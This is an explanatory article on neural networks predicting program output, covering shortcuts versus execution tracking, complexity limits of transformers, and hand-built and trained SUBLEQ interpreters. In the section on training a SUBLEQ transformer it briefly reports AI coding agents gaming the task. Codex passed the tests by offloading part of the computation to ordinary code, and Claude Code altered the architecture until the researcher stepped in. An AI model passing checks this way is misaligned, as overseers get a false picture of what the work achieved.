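# Neural prediction of program output: branches, loops and whether models track execution

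## What predicting a program's output involves

Program output prediction is the task of working out what a computer program will print from its text, without running it. Normally, software called an interpreter produces the output by reading the program's instructions and carrying them out one at a time. In research on this task, a neural network predicts the output instead. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes on examples. Some of these networks learn only from small artificial programs paired with their outputs. Others are large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text across huge collections of prose and code, and can be given the question in words.

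Predicting a program's output is of interest partly because running code can be slow. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) gives the example of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks on which a run can take up to nine hours. A model that predicted results reliably could check its own draft programs without that wait. The task is also a fairly clean way to study what a network has learned, because a short program with no random element has exactly one output, a computer can confirm it, and the rules that produce it are fully known.

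### Two worked programs

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a network on short programs in Python syntax, each of which ends by printing one whole number. The first of their two opening examples follows.

| Line of the program | What it does | Values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `j=8584` | Stores 8584 under the name j | j = 8584 |
| `for x in range(8):` | Repeats the next line eight times | x counts the passes, from 0 to 7 |
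| `j+=920` | Adds 920 to j on every pass | j = 9504, 10424, 11344, 12264, 13184, 14104, 15024, 15944 |
| `b=(1500+j)` | Adds 1500 to j and stores the sum as b | b = 17444 |
| `print((b+7567))` | Adds 7567 to b and prints the sum | 25011 appears |

The names j, x and b are variables, which hold values. The *program state* at any moment consists of the values of all variables and the position of the next instruction. At the end of the third pass through the loop, for instance, j is 11344, x is 2, and the program is about to begin a fourth pass. A *loop* is a block of instructions that a program repeats, either a fixed number of times (a `for` loop, as here) or while some condition holds (a `while` loop). Because of the loop, the program performs the addition eight times, although it is written only once.

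*Control flow* is the order in which a program carries out its instructions. An *execution trace* lists the instructions carried out in a run, usually with the program state after each. The right-hand column of the table is an abbreviated trace. *Execution semantics* are the rules for how each instruction of a language changes the program state. For example, `j+=920` adds 920 to j and leaves b unchanged.

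The second example contains a *branch*, a point where a condition decides what the program does next. The program sets i to 8827 and c to i minus 5347, which is 3480. It then runs `print((c + 8704) if 2641 < 8500 else 5308)`. Because 2641 is less than 8500, it evaluates the expression before `if` and prints 3480 + 8704, which is 12184. If the condition were false, it would print 5308.

Each answer can be reached in more than one way. An interpreter running the first program adds 920 eight times, but 8584 + 8 × 920 gives the same answer, 15944, with one multiplication and one addition. In the second program, a predictor that always chose the expression before `if` would reach 12184 without comparing any numbers. We therefore can't tell from a correct answer alone which method produced it.

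Some loops can't be compressed this way. *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) uses a function based on the Collatz sequence, which halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and continues until it reaches 1. The function returns the number of passes. Each pass depends on the result of the previous one, so no single multiplication can replace the loop. For the starting number 3038, a language model gave a plausible but wrong count when it used *direct prediction*, giving the output at once. The paper reports that *trace prediction*, where the model writes out the intermediate program states before it answers, is generally more accurate, although it becomes impractical or even inaccurate on long runs.

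### Three explanations of a correct answer

One possibility is that the network relies on *surface patterns*, regularities in the text of programs that help it guess outputs without applying the language's rules. Another program in the 2014 paper runs two loops, fourteen passes in all, and then prints 340434 if the result is below 287035 and 523084 otherwise. All four versions of the network that Zaremba and Sutskever compared gave the right answer, 523084. But both possible outputs appear in the program's text, so copying one of them at random would succeed half the time.

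A network may instead have learned a *shortcut*, a method that reaches the answer in fewer steps than the program takes. Replacing eight equal additions with a multiplication is correct for any number of passes, but adding two numbers digit by digit while ignoring carries is correct only when no carry occurs. Zaremba and Sutskever raise the possibility that their own network ignores carries.

Whether a shortcut works can depend on the training data. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a machine that stores one bit and has two instructions, "toggle the bit" and "do nothing". One can find the final bit by following it through the sequence, or by counting the toggles and checking whether the total is odd. Both methods are exact, but a network that counts must still learn from examples which totals are odd, so it can fail on totals that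 were rare in training. The transformers in the study, the type of network behind most language models, scored above 99% on sequences like the training ones, but their accuracy fell on unusual totals and on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates a stored state after every symbol, stayed at 100%.

The remaining explanation is *state tracking*, in which the network keeps a current record of the program state as it processes the instructions. On the first worked program, it would hold 9504 for j, then 10424, and so on up to 15944.

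These explanations lead to different expectations once a test departs from the training examples.

| Test | Surface patterns | Shortcut | Step-by-step state tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops longer than any in training | Accuracy falls towards guessing | Accuracy holds if the shortcut is valid and fully learned, and drops at unfamiliar counts otherwise | Accuracy holds, apart from slips that build up over the steps |
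| Unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy falls where the old regularities no longer apply | Accuracy holds only where the shortcut's conditions do | Accuracy holds if the network can perform each single step on the new values |
| Rewritten code with the same output | Answers shift with names and layout | Answers survive if the rewrite keeps the feature that the shortcut uses | Answers stay the same |
| Altered language rules | Answers fit the old rules | Answers go wrong unless the shortcut also suits the new rules | Answers fit the new rules only if the network can take its rules from the question |
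| Internal activations | No record of intermediate states that affects the answer | A record of some other quantity, such as a total count | A record of each variable's current value, which affects the answer |

None of these tests is enough on its own to establish whether a network tracks execution. A network that tracks states will still fail on a long loop if it makes a small error on every pass, so failure on long loops is weaker evidence against tracking than it first appears.

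Rewriting is attractive because software can do it automatically. A *meaning-preserving rewrite* changes a program's text but not its output on any input, for example by renaming j or writing out the eight additions as eight lines. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) relies on the idea that a model that captures a program's meaning should handle the rewritten form as well as the original. The choice of names doesn't change the output an interpreter produces, but *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes earlier work in which nonsense or misleading names substantially lowered the performance of CodeBERT, a language model for code. That experiment concerned code analysis in general, so it shows that CodeBERT depends on names but doesn't show how a model predicts outputs.

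A harder test changes the programming language's rules. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell a model, among other changes, that `+` now means subtraction, so 2+2 comes to 0. A model that fails may never have applied rules at all, or it may apply the usual rules competently but be unable to replace them. A pocket calculator with addition built into its circuits would also fail this test, even though it does compute sums.

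Internal activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output, offer more direct evidence. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the current value of j, from those activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use that quantity, so researchers test for use with an *intervention*, in which they replace part of the activations and check whether the answer changes accordingly. One network may also combine methods, tracking j through a short loop and guessing the outcome of a long one.

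### How to score a prediction

Scores on all of these tests depend on what counts as a correct answer. *Exact match* gives credit only if the whole output is right, while *per-character accuracy* gives credit for each correct digit or symbol. If a network gets each of five digits right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole number right with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the same approximation to explain how a steady improvement on single symbols can look like a sudden jump under exact match. They acknowledge that independence is not strictly true. This matters for sums, because one missed carry may make several digits wrong. With 90% accuracy on each digit, the share of fully correct numbers could be anywhere from 50%, if no number had more than one wrong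 digit, to 90%, if every incorrect number had all five digits wrong.

A sample from the 2014 paper shows how far the measures can differ. The program starts at 1079, adds 4729 ten times and prints 48369. One version of the network gave 48009, which has three of the five digits right but scores zero on exact match. The other three versions gave 48017, 48011 and 48101. All four got the leading 48 right and the middle digits wrong, as one might expect from a rough estimate of the answer's size. Such partial knowledge raises per-character accuracy, as does knowing the final digit of a sum, which can also be easy to get. In the first worked program, the final digit depends only on the final digits of the numbers involved: 4, eight zeros, 0 and 7 add up to 11, so the answer must end in 1.

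The score also needs a baseline. Outputs in the 2014 experiments use twelve symbols (ten digits, a minus sign and a dot that marks the end), so random guessing gets about 8.3% of characters right. In a sample of 10,000 of the simpler programs, 20.3% of outputs began with a 1, so always guessing 1 for the first character would do noticeably better than chance.

Zaremba and Sutskever measured their 2014 accuracy scores under *teacher forcing*, which means supplying the correct earlier part of an answer while the network predicts the next part. They expected accuracy to be lower without this help. When the network above wrongly predicted 0 as the third digit, it received the correct digit, 3, before predicting the fourth. Each digit of 48009 is therefore a separate guess, and the network might have produced a different number on its own. Exact match is less affected. If a network always gives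 its most probable digit, it produces the whole number correctly on its own exactly when it gets every digit right under teacher forcing.

The distinction matters more as outputs grow longer, and written traces can be very long. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, calculate that an error rate of 1% per token (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol) gives a more than 86% chance of at least one error within 200 tokens. They also warn about training with teacher forcing, its more common use. A network that always sees the correct beginning of an answer during training may learn an easy trick for continuing it and never learn to produce the beginning itself.

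### Whether program text alone can teach meaning

A philosophical dispute about what a network could learn from code underlies the experiments. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of a language cannot learn its meaning. They take the meaning of a program in Java, another widely used language, to be the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They say this request is deliberately absurd, because the training data does not contain the information the task requires.

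One objection is that real code does contain such information, because programmers write unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the expected result. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if the learner's developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) reply that a line such as `x = 3; assert x == 3` gives indirect evidence of what assignment does, because programmers tend to write assertions that hold. They then ask how much an ideal learner could learn from such evidence if it could check whether any two expressions have the same value.

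According to Merrill and colleagues, a finite number of checks is enough to recover which expressions are equal if every expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs, as in plain arithmetic. Variables break that condition, since x may be 3 in one program and 2 in the next. For one class of languages based on Python, they prove that no finite number of checks is enough. Their proof uses programs that test whether a number is below a constant M, which may be infinite. However many numbers have passed the test, a larger one might still fail.

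The dispute is less relevant to the 2014 network because its training examples included every program's output. Bender and Koller's argument concerns models that never see outputs. A language model trained on public code falls somewhere in between, because its training data includes unit tests that show the expected outputs of some of the code.

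## Whether a network can act as an interpreter, and whether training finds one

An interpreter can run every program in its language, however long the run takes. Saying that a neural network could do the same can mean three things: that suitable weights (the numbers that training adjusts) exist, that training can find them, or that ordinary training on program text does find them. Researchers have established the first claim by working out suitable weights without training, although it probably fails for networks that must answer in a single pass. There is good evidence for the second claim, but only for a very small computer, and the third doesn't follow from either of the others.

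### Why loops strain a network of fixed depth

Each layer of a transformer updates a list of numbers for every token at once, using only what earlier layers produced. If each iteration of a loop needs the result of the one before, a 32-layer network that carries out one iteration per layer can complete only 32 iterations. Code without a loop poses the same problem if every line depends on the previous one, but a loop lets a short program run for many steps. Changing `range(8)` to `range(8000)` adds only three characters but raises the number of iterations from 8 to 8,000.

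Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this intuition precise by comparing transformers with circuits of threshold gates. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. They proved that such a circuit can reproduce what a transformer computes on n tokens. The number of gates grows only polynomially with n, and the circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, doesn't grow. The problems that these circuits can solve make up the class TC⁰.

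The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and answers in one pass, without reading back anything it has written. It also assumes that each number inside the transformer has on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input, so doubling the input allows only a constant number of extra bits. This assumption is fairly mild, since real transformers use perhaps 16 or 32 bits however long the input is. Some earlier proofs that transformers can simulate any computer relied on infinite precision.

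The theorem concerns exact answers on inputs of every length, so it doesn't imply that a given model will fail on a loop of twenty passes. Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer may solve hard problems easily when the input length n is small. They also prove that a transformer can correctly evaluate any circuit of this shallow kind when the circuit is part of the input. One forward pass is therefore enough to interpret some programs that don't require long chains of dependent steps.

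### Tracking five items

The standard example of a problem that seems to need such a chain requires remembering very little. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and a program is a list of instructions, each either p or q. Instruction p moves the cup in place 1 to place 2, the cup in place 2 to place 3, and the cup in place 3 to place 1. Instruction q does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Starting from ABCDE, p followed by q gives CAEBD, but q followed by p gives EABCD. Counting the instructions, which was enough for the toggle machine described earlier, doesn't work here because their order matters.

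These instructions can produce only 60 arrangements, so a recurrent network could in principle follow them indefinitely by updating one stored arrangement. Tracking the cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth may grow in proportion to log n. A standard conjecture holds that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If so, no transformer that answers in one pass and meets the assumptions above can track five cups through lists of every length. Circuits of fixed depth are enough for four cups.

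A network can still track the cups in far fewer rounds than there are instructions. "p then q" is itself a rearrangement, which turns ABCDE into CAEBD, so the network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Liu, Ash and colleagues used this idea to build transformers that simulate any machine with a finite number of states, using a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length. They also found that some machines, including the toggle machine, need only a fixed number of layers.

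Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that the logarithmic construction by Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length. It also leaves out residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward in a normal transformer. Their version keeps those connections and uses the same weights for all lengths. For n rearrangements, it repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then applies nine final layers. A sequence of 1,000 rearrangements therefore takes 89 layers.

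If the weights may vary with length, 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, with the logarithm again rounded up. By this formula, a 32-layer transformer can handle sequences of up to 64 instructions, and an 80-layer one up to 262,144. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which appear to leave out the rounding. A fixed depth can therefore be enough for inputs of realistic length, at least for a machine with so few states.

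To see whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without repeated layers, on 100 million sequences of five-item rearrangements. The task comes from *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024). They measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95% accurate, and kept the best of several training runs for each size. On their fitted lines, going from 6 to 24 layers extends that distance from about 23 rearrangements to about 310, while making a six-layer network eight times wider extends it only from about 9 to 30.

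In the fit, each doubling of the length required 4.8 more layers, close to the theoretical 4. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that the networks learned a construction of comparable efficiency. The match makes that plausible, although measuring accuracy doesn't reveal what the layers compute. The networks also received much more feedback than they would have if trained only on final outputs, because they had to give the current arrangement after every instruction and were corrected each time.

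Combining steps in pairs is harder for programs in general, because it requires a short description of what two steps do to every possible state. Two passes of `j+=920` simply add 1,840. For the Collatz function from the previous section, the description gets longer with each added pass. One pass applies one of two formulas, depending on whether the number is even. Two passes can amount to any of three formulas, and three passes to any of five.

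This approach is also limited because transformers whose depth grows with log n cannot evaluate arbitrary logic circuits, unless another standard conjecture is false. A program that consists only of assignments such as `c = a and not b` is equivalent to a logic circuit, so these transformers may be unable to predict its output even though the program has no loops or branches.

### Writing steps down and repeating layers

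A transformer that writes out intermediate steps avoids the one-pass limit, because the whole network runs again for each new token and can read the tokens it has already written. Its chain of dependent steps can be as long as its output. In the cups example, it would write CABDE after instruction p, read that back, apply q and write CAEBD.

What a transformer can compute depends on how many steps it writes out. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to log n does not take it beyond TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that a number proportional to n is enough to simulate any machine with a fixed, finite set of states, which includes the cups. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with no bound on the written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical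 model of a general computer.

Repeating layers works similarly, but keeps the intermediate state in the network's activations instead of writing it as text. For the cups, repeating a block about log n times takes far fewer steps than writing n arrangements. That saving isn't guaranteed for a general interpreter, and the constructions below repeat the network once for every instruction the program executes.

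### A one-instruction computer

An interpreter is easier to build by hand for a very small language. SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero", has a single instruction that takes three addresses, a, b and c. The instruction subtracts the value in memory cell a from the value in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to the instruction at address c. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, SUBLEQ can express any computation.

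The loop from the first worked program, which adds 920 to 8584 eight times, can be written as follows. Cell A holds −920, J holds 8584, ONE holds 1, N holds 8 and Z holds 0.

| Position | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SUBLEQ(A, J, 2) | Subtracts −920 from J, then continues at 2 whatever the result |
| 2 | SUBLEQ(ONE, N, 4) | Subtracts 1 from N and jumps to 4 once N reaches 0 |
| 3 | SUBLEQ(Z, Z, 1) | Subtracts 0 from 0, so it always jumps back to 1 |
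| 4 | End | Leaves the state unchanged |

The run takes 23 instructions, three on each of the first seven passes and two on the last. SUBLEQ needs no separate loop instruction, because a loop is a branch back to an earlier position.

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, worked out the weights of a transformer that runs such programs. Its input contains the program, the memory, a scratchpad for temporary values and a program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. One trip through its ten layers executes one instruction, and the output becomes the next input. The table shows instruction 2 on the first and last passes of the loop.

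| Stage | Layers | First pass | Last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 1 | Copies the addresses of ONE, N and instruction 4 | The same |
| Fetch the values | 1 | Copies 1 and 8 | Copies 1 and 1 |
| Subtract | 3 | 8 − 1 = 7 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Write the result | 1 | N becomes 7 | N becomes 0 |
| Branch | 3 | 7 is above zero, so the counter moves to 3 | 0 meets the condition, so the counter moves to 4 |
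| Remove small errors | 1 | Restores exact values | The same |

The fetching uses attention, the part of a transformer that lets one position copy information from others. Each address is a binary number written as a list of +1s and −1s. With three binary digits, address 5 is (+1, −1, +1). Attention compares two addresses by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, so address 5 scores 3 against itself and at most 1 against any other address. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant puts almost all the attention weight on the matching address. The little weight left on other addresses causes a small error, which the last layer rounds away before it can build up over many instructions.

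The network does the subtraction the same way as ordinary computer hardware. It flips every binary digit of the number being subtracted, adds 1, and adds the result to the other number. For example, 1 in eight digits is 00000001. Flipping the digits gives 11111110, and adding 1 gives 11111111, which stands for −1. Adding this to 00001000, or 8, gives 00000111, or 7, once the digit carried off the left-hand end is dropped.

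The branch relies on ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The preprint of *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) gives a simple formula for testing whether a whole number x is zero or less:

flag = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

For x = 7 this gives 1 − 7 + 6 = 0, and for x = 0 it gives 1. The network has both possible next addresses available and uses the flag to select one:

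next = 2 ReLU(following address − flag) + 2 ReLU(jump address − (1 − flag)) − 1

The formula applies to each +1 or −1 separately. It gives the following address when the flag is 0 and the jump address when the flag is 1, because the part with the other address vanishes. The network therefore makes the choice by arithmetic on addresses and needs no separate pathway for each route through a program.

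The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the program or the run. Our loop would go through the ten layers 23 times. *ALTA* (2024), a later compiler that translates programs into transformer weights, needs three layers per instruction. Unlike the design by Giannou and colleagues, it allows programs to rewrite their own instructions. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) runs SUBLEQ on a repeated 23-layer network without attention.

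### Programs in the weights and programs in the input

In the SUBLEQ transformer, the weights contain the language's rules and the input contains the program. A network's weights can instead contain a single program, so that the network computes that program's output but doesn't interpret other programs. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves that feedforward networks, which send data through their layers once and have no attention, can encode any program in a small language. The language has non-negative whole numbers, addition, subtraction, comparisons, nested for-loops and one-line if-statements of the form `c = a if cond else b`.

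ReLU units can handle such an if-statement in much the same way as they select the next address. In the second worked program from the previous section, the condition is true, so the network must select 12184 over 5308. If we know that no value exceeds 20,000, the network can subtract 20,000 from 5308, use a ReLU to turn the negative result into 0, and add the two candidates to get 12184 + 0 = 12184. A feedforward network can't return to an earlier layer, so it must contain a copy of a for-loop's body for every pass it may have to perform. Chatterjee and Sudijono therefore build a separate network for each maximum input size N.

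They use the encoding to prove a result about learning a single program from n examples of its inputs and outputs. If we choose the network with the shortest description among all those that fit every example, its expected error on new inputs from the same range shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Longer programs and programs with more variables need more examples. Repeated copies of a loop's body add little to the length of the description, because it can store the body once along with the number of repetitions.

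One of their programs checks whether a number is prime by trying every product of two smaller numbers in a double loop. For inputs up to N, the guaranteed error is of the order of (ln N)/n. Primes make up about 1/(ln N) of these numbers, so always answering "not prime" has an error rate of only about 1/(ln N). Ignoring constant factors, the guarantee is much better than this only when n is much larger than (ln N)², which is about 190 for N = 1,000,000.

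Chatterjee and Sudijono assume that we can pick out the network with the shortest description, and they prove the result by counting how few networks have short descriptions. Normal training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error on the training examples. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent finds the network with the shortest description, so the result isn't evidence that training finds programs. The guarantee also doesn't extend to inputs longer than those in training.

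Another way to store a program in the weights is to let the network write down its progress. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) gives each line of a program its own group of attention heads, the separate units that do the copying in an attention layer. All the groups fetch the values for their lines at the same time, and the tokens that the network writes record how the active line changes the memory. *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the algorithm in the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. Its two-layer attention network can emulate any algorithm in a class that includes linear regression, but each one must be simple enough for a single attention layer.

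The company Percepta has built a more practical interpreter. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a seven-layer transformer whose weights implement WebAssembly, a low-level language into which other software can translate C programs. The network receives a program as tokens and writes an execution trace. To add 3 and 5, it writes 3, 5 and 8, then outputs 8 and halts. Alongside the trace values, it records changes in the size of the stack, which holds temporary values. The change is +1 for 3, +1 for 5, and −1 for 8, because the addition replaces two values with their sum.

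A transformer can't erase what it has written, so this one works out the current state from the trace when needed. It adds up the recorded changes to get the size of the stack, and finds the next instruction's position in the same way. To find a value in memory, it looks back to where it last stored something at that address. Each attention head represents an address j as (2j, −j²) and searches for address i with (i, 1). The score, 2ij − j², is highest when j equals i. If i is 5, for example, addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24.

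The two-number format also saves time. A transformer normally compares each new token with everything before it, so each step of a long run takes longer than the last. With only two numbers per address, the software can treat past entries as points on a plane and search them geometrically, in time that grows with the logarithm of the trace's length. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, runs of millions of steps, and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

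Percepta compiled the interpreter, translating its logic directly into the model's numerical weights, although Tzamos sometimes writes that the model "learns" it. The long error-free runs therefore show what a transformer can do with the right weights, but provide little evidence about whether training would find them. Other engineers have since applied the approach to existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Divyansh Agrawal's Qwenputer, a computer compiled into the weights of a pretrained model.

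### Training a SUBLEQ transformer

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind the looped SUBLEQ transformer, also wanted to know whether training could produce a transformer that executes SUBLEQ. *Can You Train a Computer?* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) describes a standard six-layer transformer with 4.9 million weights that learned to do this. The simulated computer has 32 memory cells, each holding a whole number from −128 to 127. The input has 33 tokens, one for the program counter and one for each cell, so the program and its data have to share the 32 cells.

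The network trained only on single steps. Each example paired a complete state with the state that a normal SUBLEQ interpreter produces one instruction later, and most examples came from random programs. To run a whole program, ordinary software feeds each output back in as the next input. The network predicted all of about 3,700 held-out single steps correctly. It also gave correct results on more than 99.5% of about 800 runs of programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots. The longest correct run took 61 steps to compute the square root of 100.

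The results on whole runs are stronger evidence than the perfect score on single steps. A network that gets 0.08% of steps wrong would have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,700 single-step tests. If its errors were independent, it would also fail about 5% of 61-step runs. Fewer than about four of the 800 runs failed, so the tested network's error rate on typical steps was probably lower than 0.08%.

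"Unseen" has a limited meaning here. The network never trained on a complete run of any program, but its training data included individual steps from multiplication runs. It receives only the current state, so it handles the sixty-first step the same way as the first. It succeeds on long runs because the repetition happens outside the network. The network still had to learn to carry out one instruction correctly in any state it might meet, which is demanding because it involves finding the right cells, subtracting and deciding which instruction to run next.

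One obstacle was that a single instruction changes only about two of the 33 positions, so a network that copies its input gets about 94% of positions right without learning any SUBLEQ. Papailiopoulos reports that the solution was to weight errors on the changed positions 100 times as heavily as other errors during training. By simple arithmetic, this raises the changed positions' share of the total weight from 6% to about 87%.

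Almost all the remaining errors were copying errors. The trained network was always right about the positions that changed, but it occasionally lost one of the roughly thirty values that should have stayed the same. Papailiopoulos also found that a wide network with six layers did much better than a narrower one with twelve, though the wide network also had twice as many weights. Depth mattered far more than width in the five-item experiments, but there the network had to get through a whole sequence in one pass. Here it needs only enough layers for one instruction and enough room to carry 32 values.

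Earlier attempts had failed. A student in Papailiopoulos's group tried the same kind of training for a couple of weeks, about two years before, and gave up. In 2026 Papailiopoulos gave the problem to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both first tried to train a transformer on single steps and failed. Codex then added ordinary program code to make the branch decision and fetch values from memory. Its system passed the tests, but the transformer did only part of the computation. Claude Code switched to setting the weights by hand, which the instructions allowed, and eventually produced a working four-layer design.

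The successful training run involved a fair amount of human guidance. Claude Code had been using a separate token for each of about 65,000 possible values, and Papailiopoulos suggested splitting numbers into bytes, which reduced the vocabulary to 256. He considers this arguably the most important reason the training worked. He also stepped in when the agent altered the attention mechanism or moved the program counter outside the network. Claude Code did the engineering and had some useful ideas about the order of the training examples.

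Codex, which received mostly encouragement, attempted a harder version with values between about -8 million and 8 million. Over about 36 hours it saved 27 variants, none of which reached the required 99% accuracy, even with the extra code still in place. It had largely solved the branch decisions, but arithmetic errors on large numbers held it back.

The experiment shows that gradient descent can find an interpreter for a small computer, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens. Small changes in the number format or the weighting of errors apparently determined whether training succeeded, and Papailiopoulos doesn't report how many training runs with the final recipe would work.

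### What training on program text supplies

A language model learns under very different conditions. Each SUBLEQ example specified the entire state before and after one instruction, and random programs covered a wide range of states. Public code mostly comes without any record of its runs. Unit tests may give an expected output, but they usually omit the dozens or thousands of states in between. A model can also become much better at predicting code by learning surface patterns, just as a SUBLEQ network can reach 94% by copying, and language model training does not give the rare tokens that depend on execution a hundred times the weight of the others.

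If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as conjectured, a fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass cannot be an exact interpreter for programs of every length, whatever its weights, so training cannot produce one. It could still learn to execute short runs, or to use valid shortcuts on longer ones. Writing out a trace removes that limit, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* cautions that proofs of what such transformers can express don't directly imply that they can learn to use the written steps effectively.

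Large models may still learn to execute some code from text. The web also contains tutorials that work through code line by line, and debugging logs that show the values of variables. Papailiopoulos became interested in the subject after giving GPT-3, a 2020 language model, an odd mixture of two programming languages with a loop and some arithmetic. The model often answered such questions correctly, although he thought it very unlikely that these exact numbers had appeared in its training data. More direct evidence of how models reach such answers comes from tests of permutation tracking in a language model trained on execution traces, and from studies of how small transformers learn to look up variables.

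## Small networks trained to give only the answer

Zaremba and Sutskever trained their 2014 network on only the text of each program and the number it prints, whereas the SUBLEQ transformer learned from complete states before and after each instruction. Their experiment largely began research on output prediction as a task in its own right, and later researchers reused its programs to compare other networks.

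### How the 2014 experiment worked

A generator built the programs at random from six operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignment, if-statements and for-loops. Two settings controlled the difficulty. *Length* is the maximum number of digits in the program's numbers, and *nesting* is the number of times the generator picks an operation. For each value that an operation needs, the generator either draws a new number or reuses a piece of code it has already built. Because reuse is random, nesting sets only an upper limit on how many operations are combined, and one program with nesting 2 is `print(11332)`.

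Multiplication and loops are limited because the network reads a program once, from left to right, and does the same amount of computation for every character, so its total computation grows only in proportion to the program's length. Multiplying two long numbers generally takes more computation than that, and a loop inside a loop can carry out such a multiplication. The generator therefore never nests loops. It also caps the number of passes through a loop, and one of the two numbers in any multiplication, at four times the length setting, which is 16 for four-digit programs and 24 for six-digit ones.

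These loops are fairly easy. Every loop in the published examples adds or subtracts the same amount on each pass, so the multiplication shortcut works for all of them.

The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, with two layers of 400 memory cells and about 2.5 million weights. After each character, it updates every cell by the rule

new value = f × old value + i × g

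Here g is a candidate for new content, and f and i are numbers between 0 and 1. The network computes all three from its current input and its previous output. When f stays close to 1 and i stays close to 0, a cell keeps its value over many characters, which helps when the last line of a program uses a variable from the first line. The characters have no meaning for the network at the start, so it has to learn from examples that 7 follows 6 and that `+` means addition. It would do equally well if someone consistently swapped all the characters for others.

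### The order of the training examples

Zaremba and Sutskever found the network hard to train, so they compared four ways of ordering the examples. The *baseline* uses only programs with numbers as long and nesting as deep as in the test. The *naive* order starts with one-digit numbers and nesting 1, and adds a digit whenever progress stops. At the maximum length, it raises the nesting by one and goes back to one digit. The *mixed* order picks a random length and nesting for every example. The *combined* order takes some examples from the naive order and some from the mixed one.

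Longer numbers and deeper nesting lowered accuracy. The combined order did better than the baseline at every setting, but the naive order sometimes did worse than no curriculum. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that training only on five-digit numbers doesn't reward leaving memory free, so the network may spread five digits over all its cells. It must then reorganise everything it has learned to store a sixth digit. In their explanation, mixing in hard examples from the start prevents this.

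They didn't look inside the network's memory to check, but a side experiment fits the explanation. When the network only had to repeat a string of up to 65 digits, which requires memory but no calculation, the mixed and combined orders again always beat the other two.

The effect was largest on a separate task, adding two numbers, where the combined order reached 99% accuracy with nine digits. This is per-character accuracy under teacher forcing, so if errors were independent, roughly 90% of whole sums would be right. The paper prints twenty sums of six- and eight-digit numbers with each network's answers. The baseline network got none fully right, the naive one 2, the mixed one 15 and the combined one all 20.

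Four of the mixed network's five mistakes are missing carries. For 15982788 + 54043908, it gave 60026696 instead of 70026696. In all four, the carry must pass through at least one column that adds up to exactly 9, so checking only the next column to the right isn't enough to detect it. The combined network got these right, which is some evidence that it had learned more than the carry-free addition its developers worried about.

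Ten years later, Naïr, Yamani and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Curriculum Learning for Small Code Language Models*. They trained transformers of about a million weights from scratch on short Python programs followed by their outputs. They sorted the programs into three levels of difficulty and scored the answers by exact match.

| Training order | Closest 2014 order | Easy programs | Hard programs |
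|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programs only | Baseline | Not reported | 61.8% |
| Easy, then medium, then hard | Naive | 46.5% | 70.5% |
| All levels shuffled | Mixed | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| Easy first, then harder levels added | Combined | 82.6% | 70.1% |
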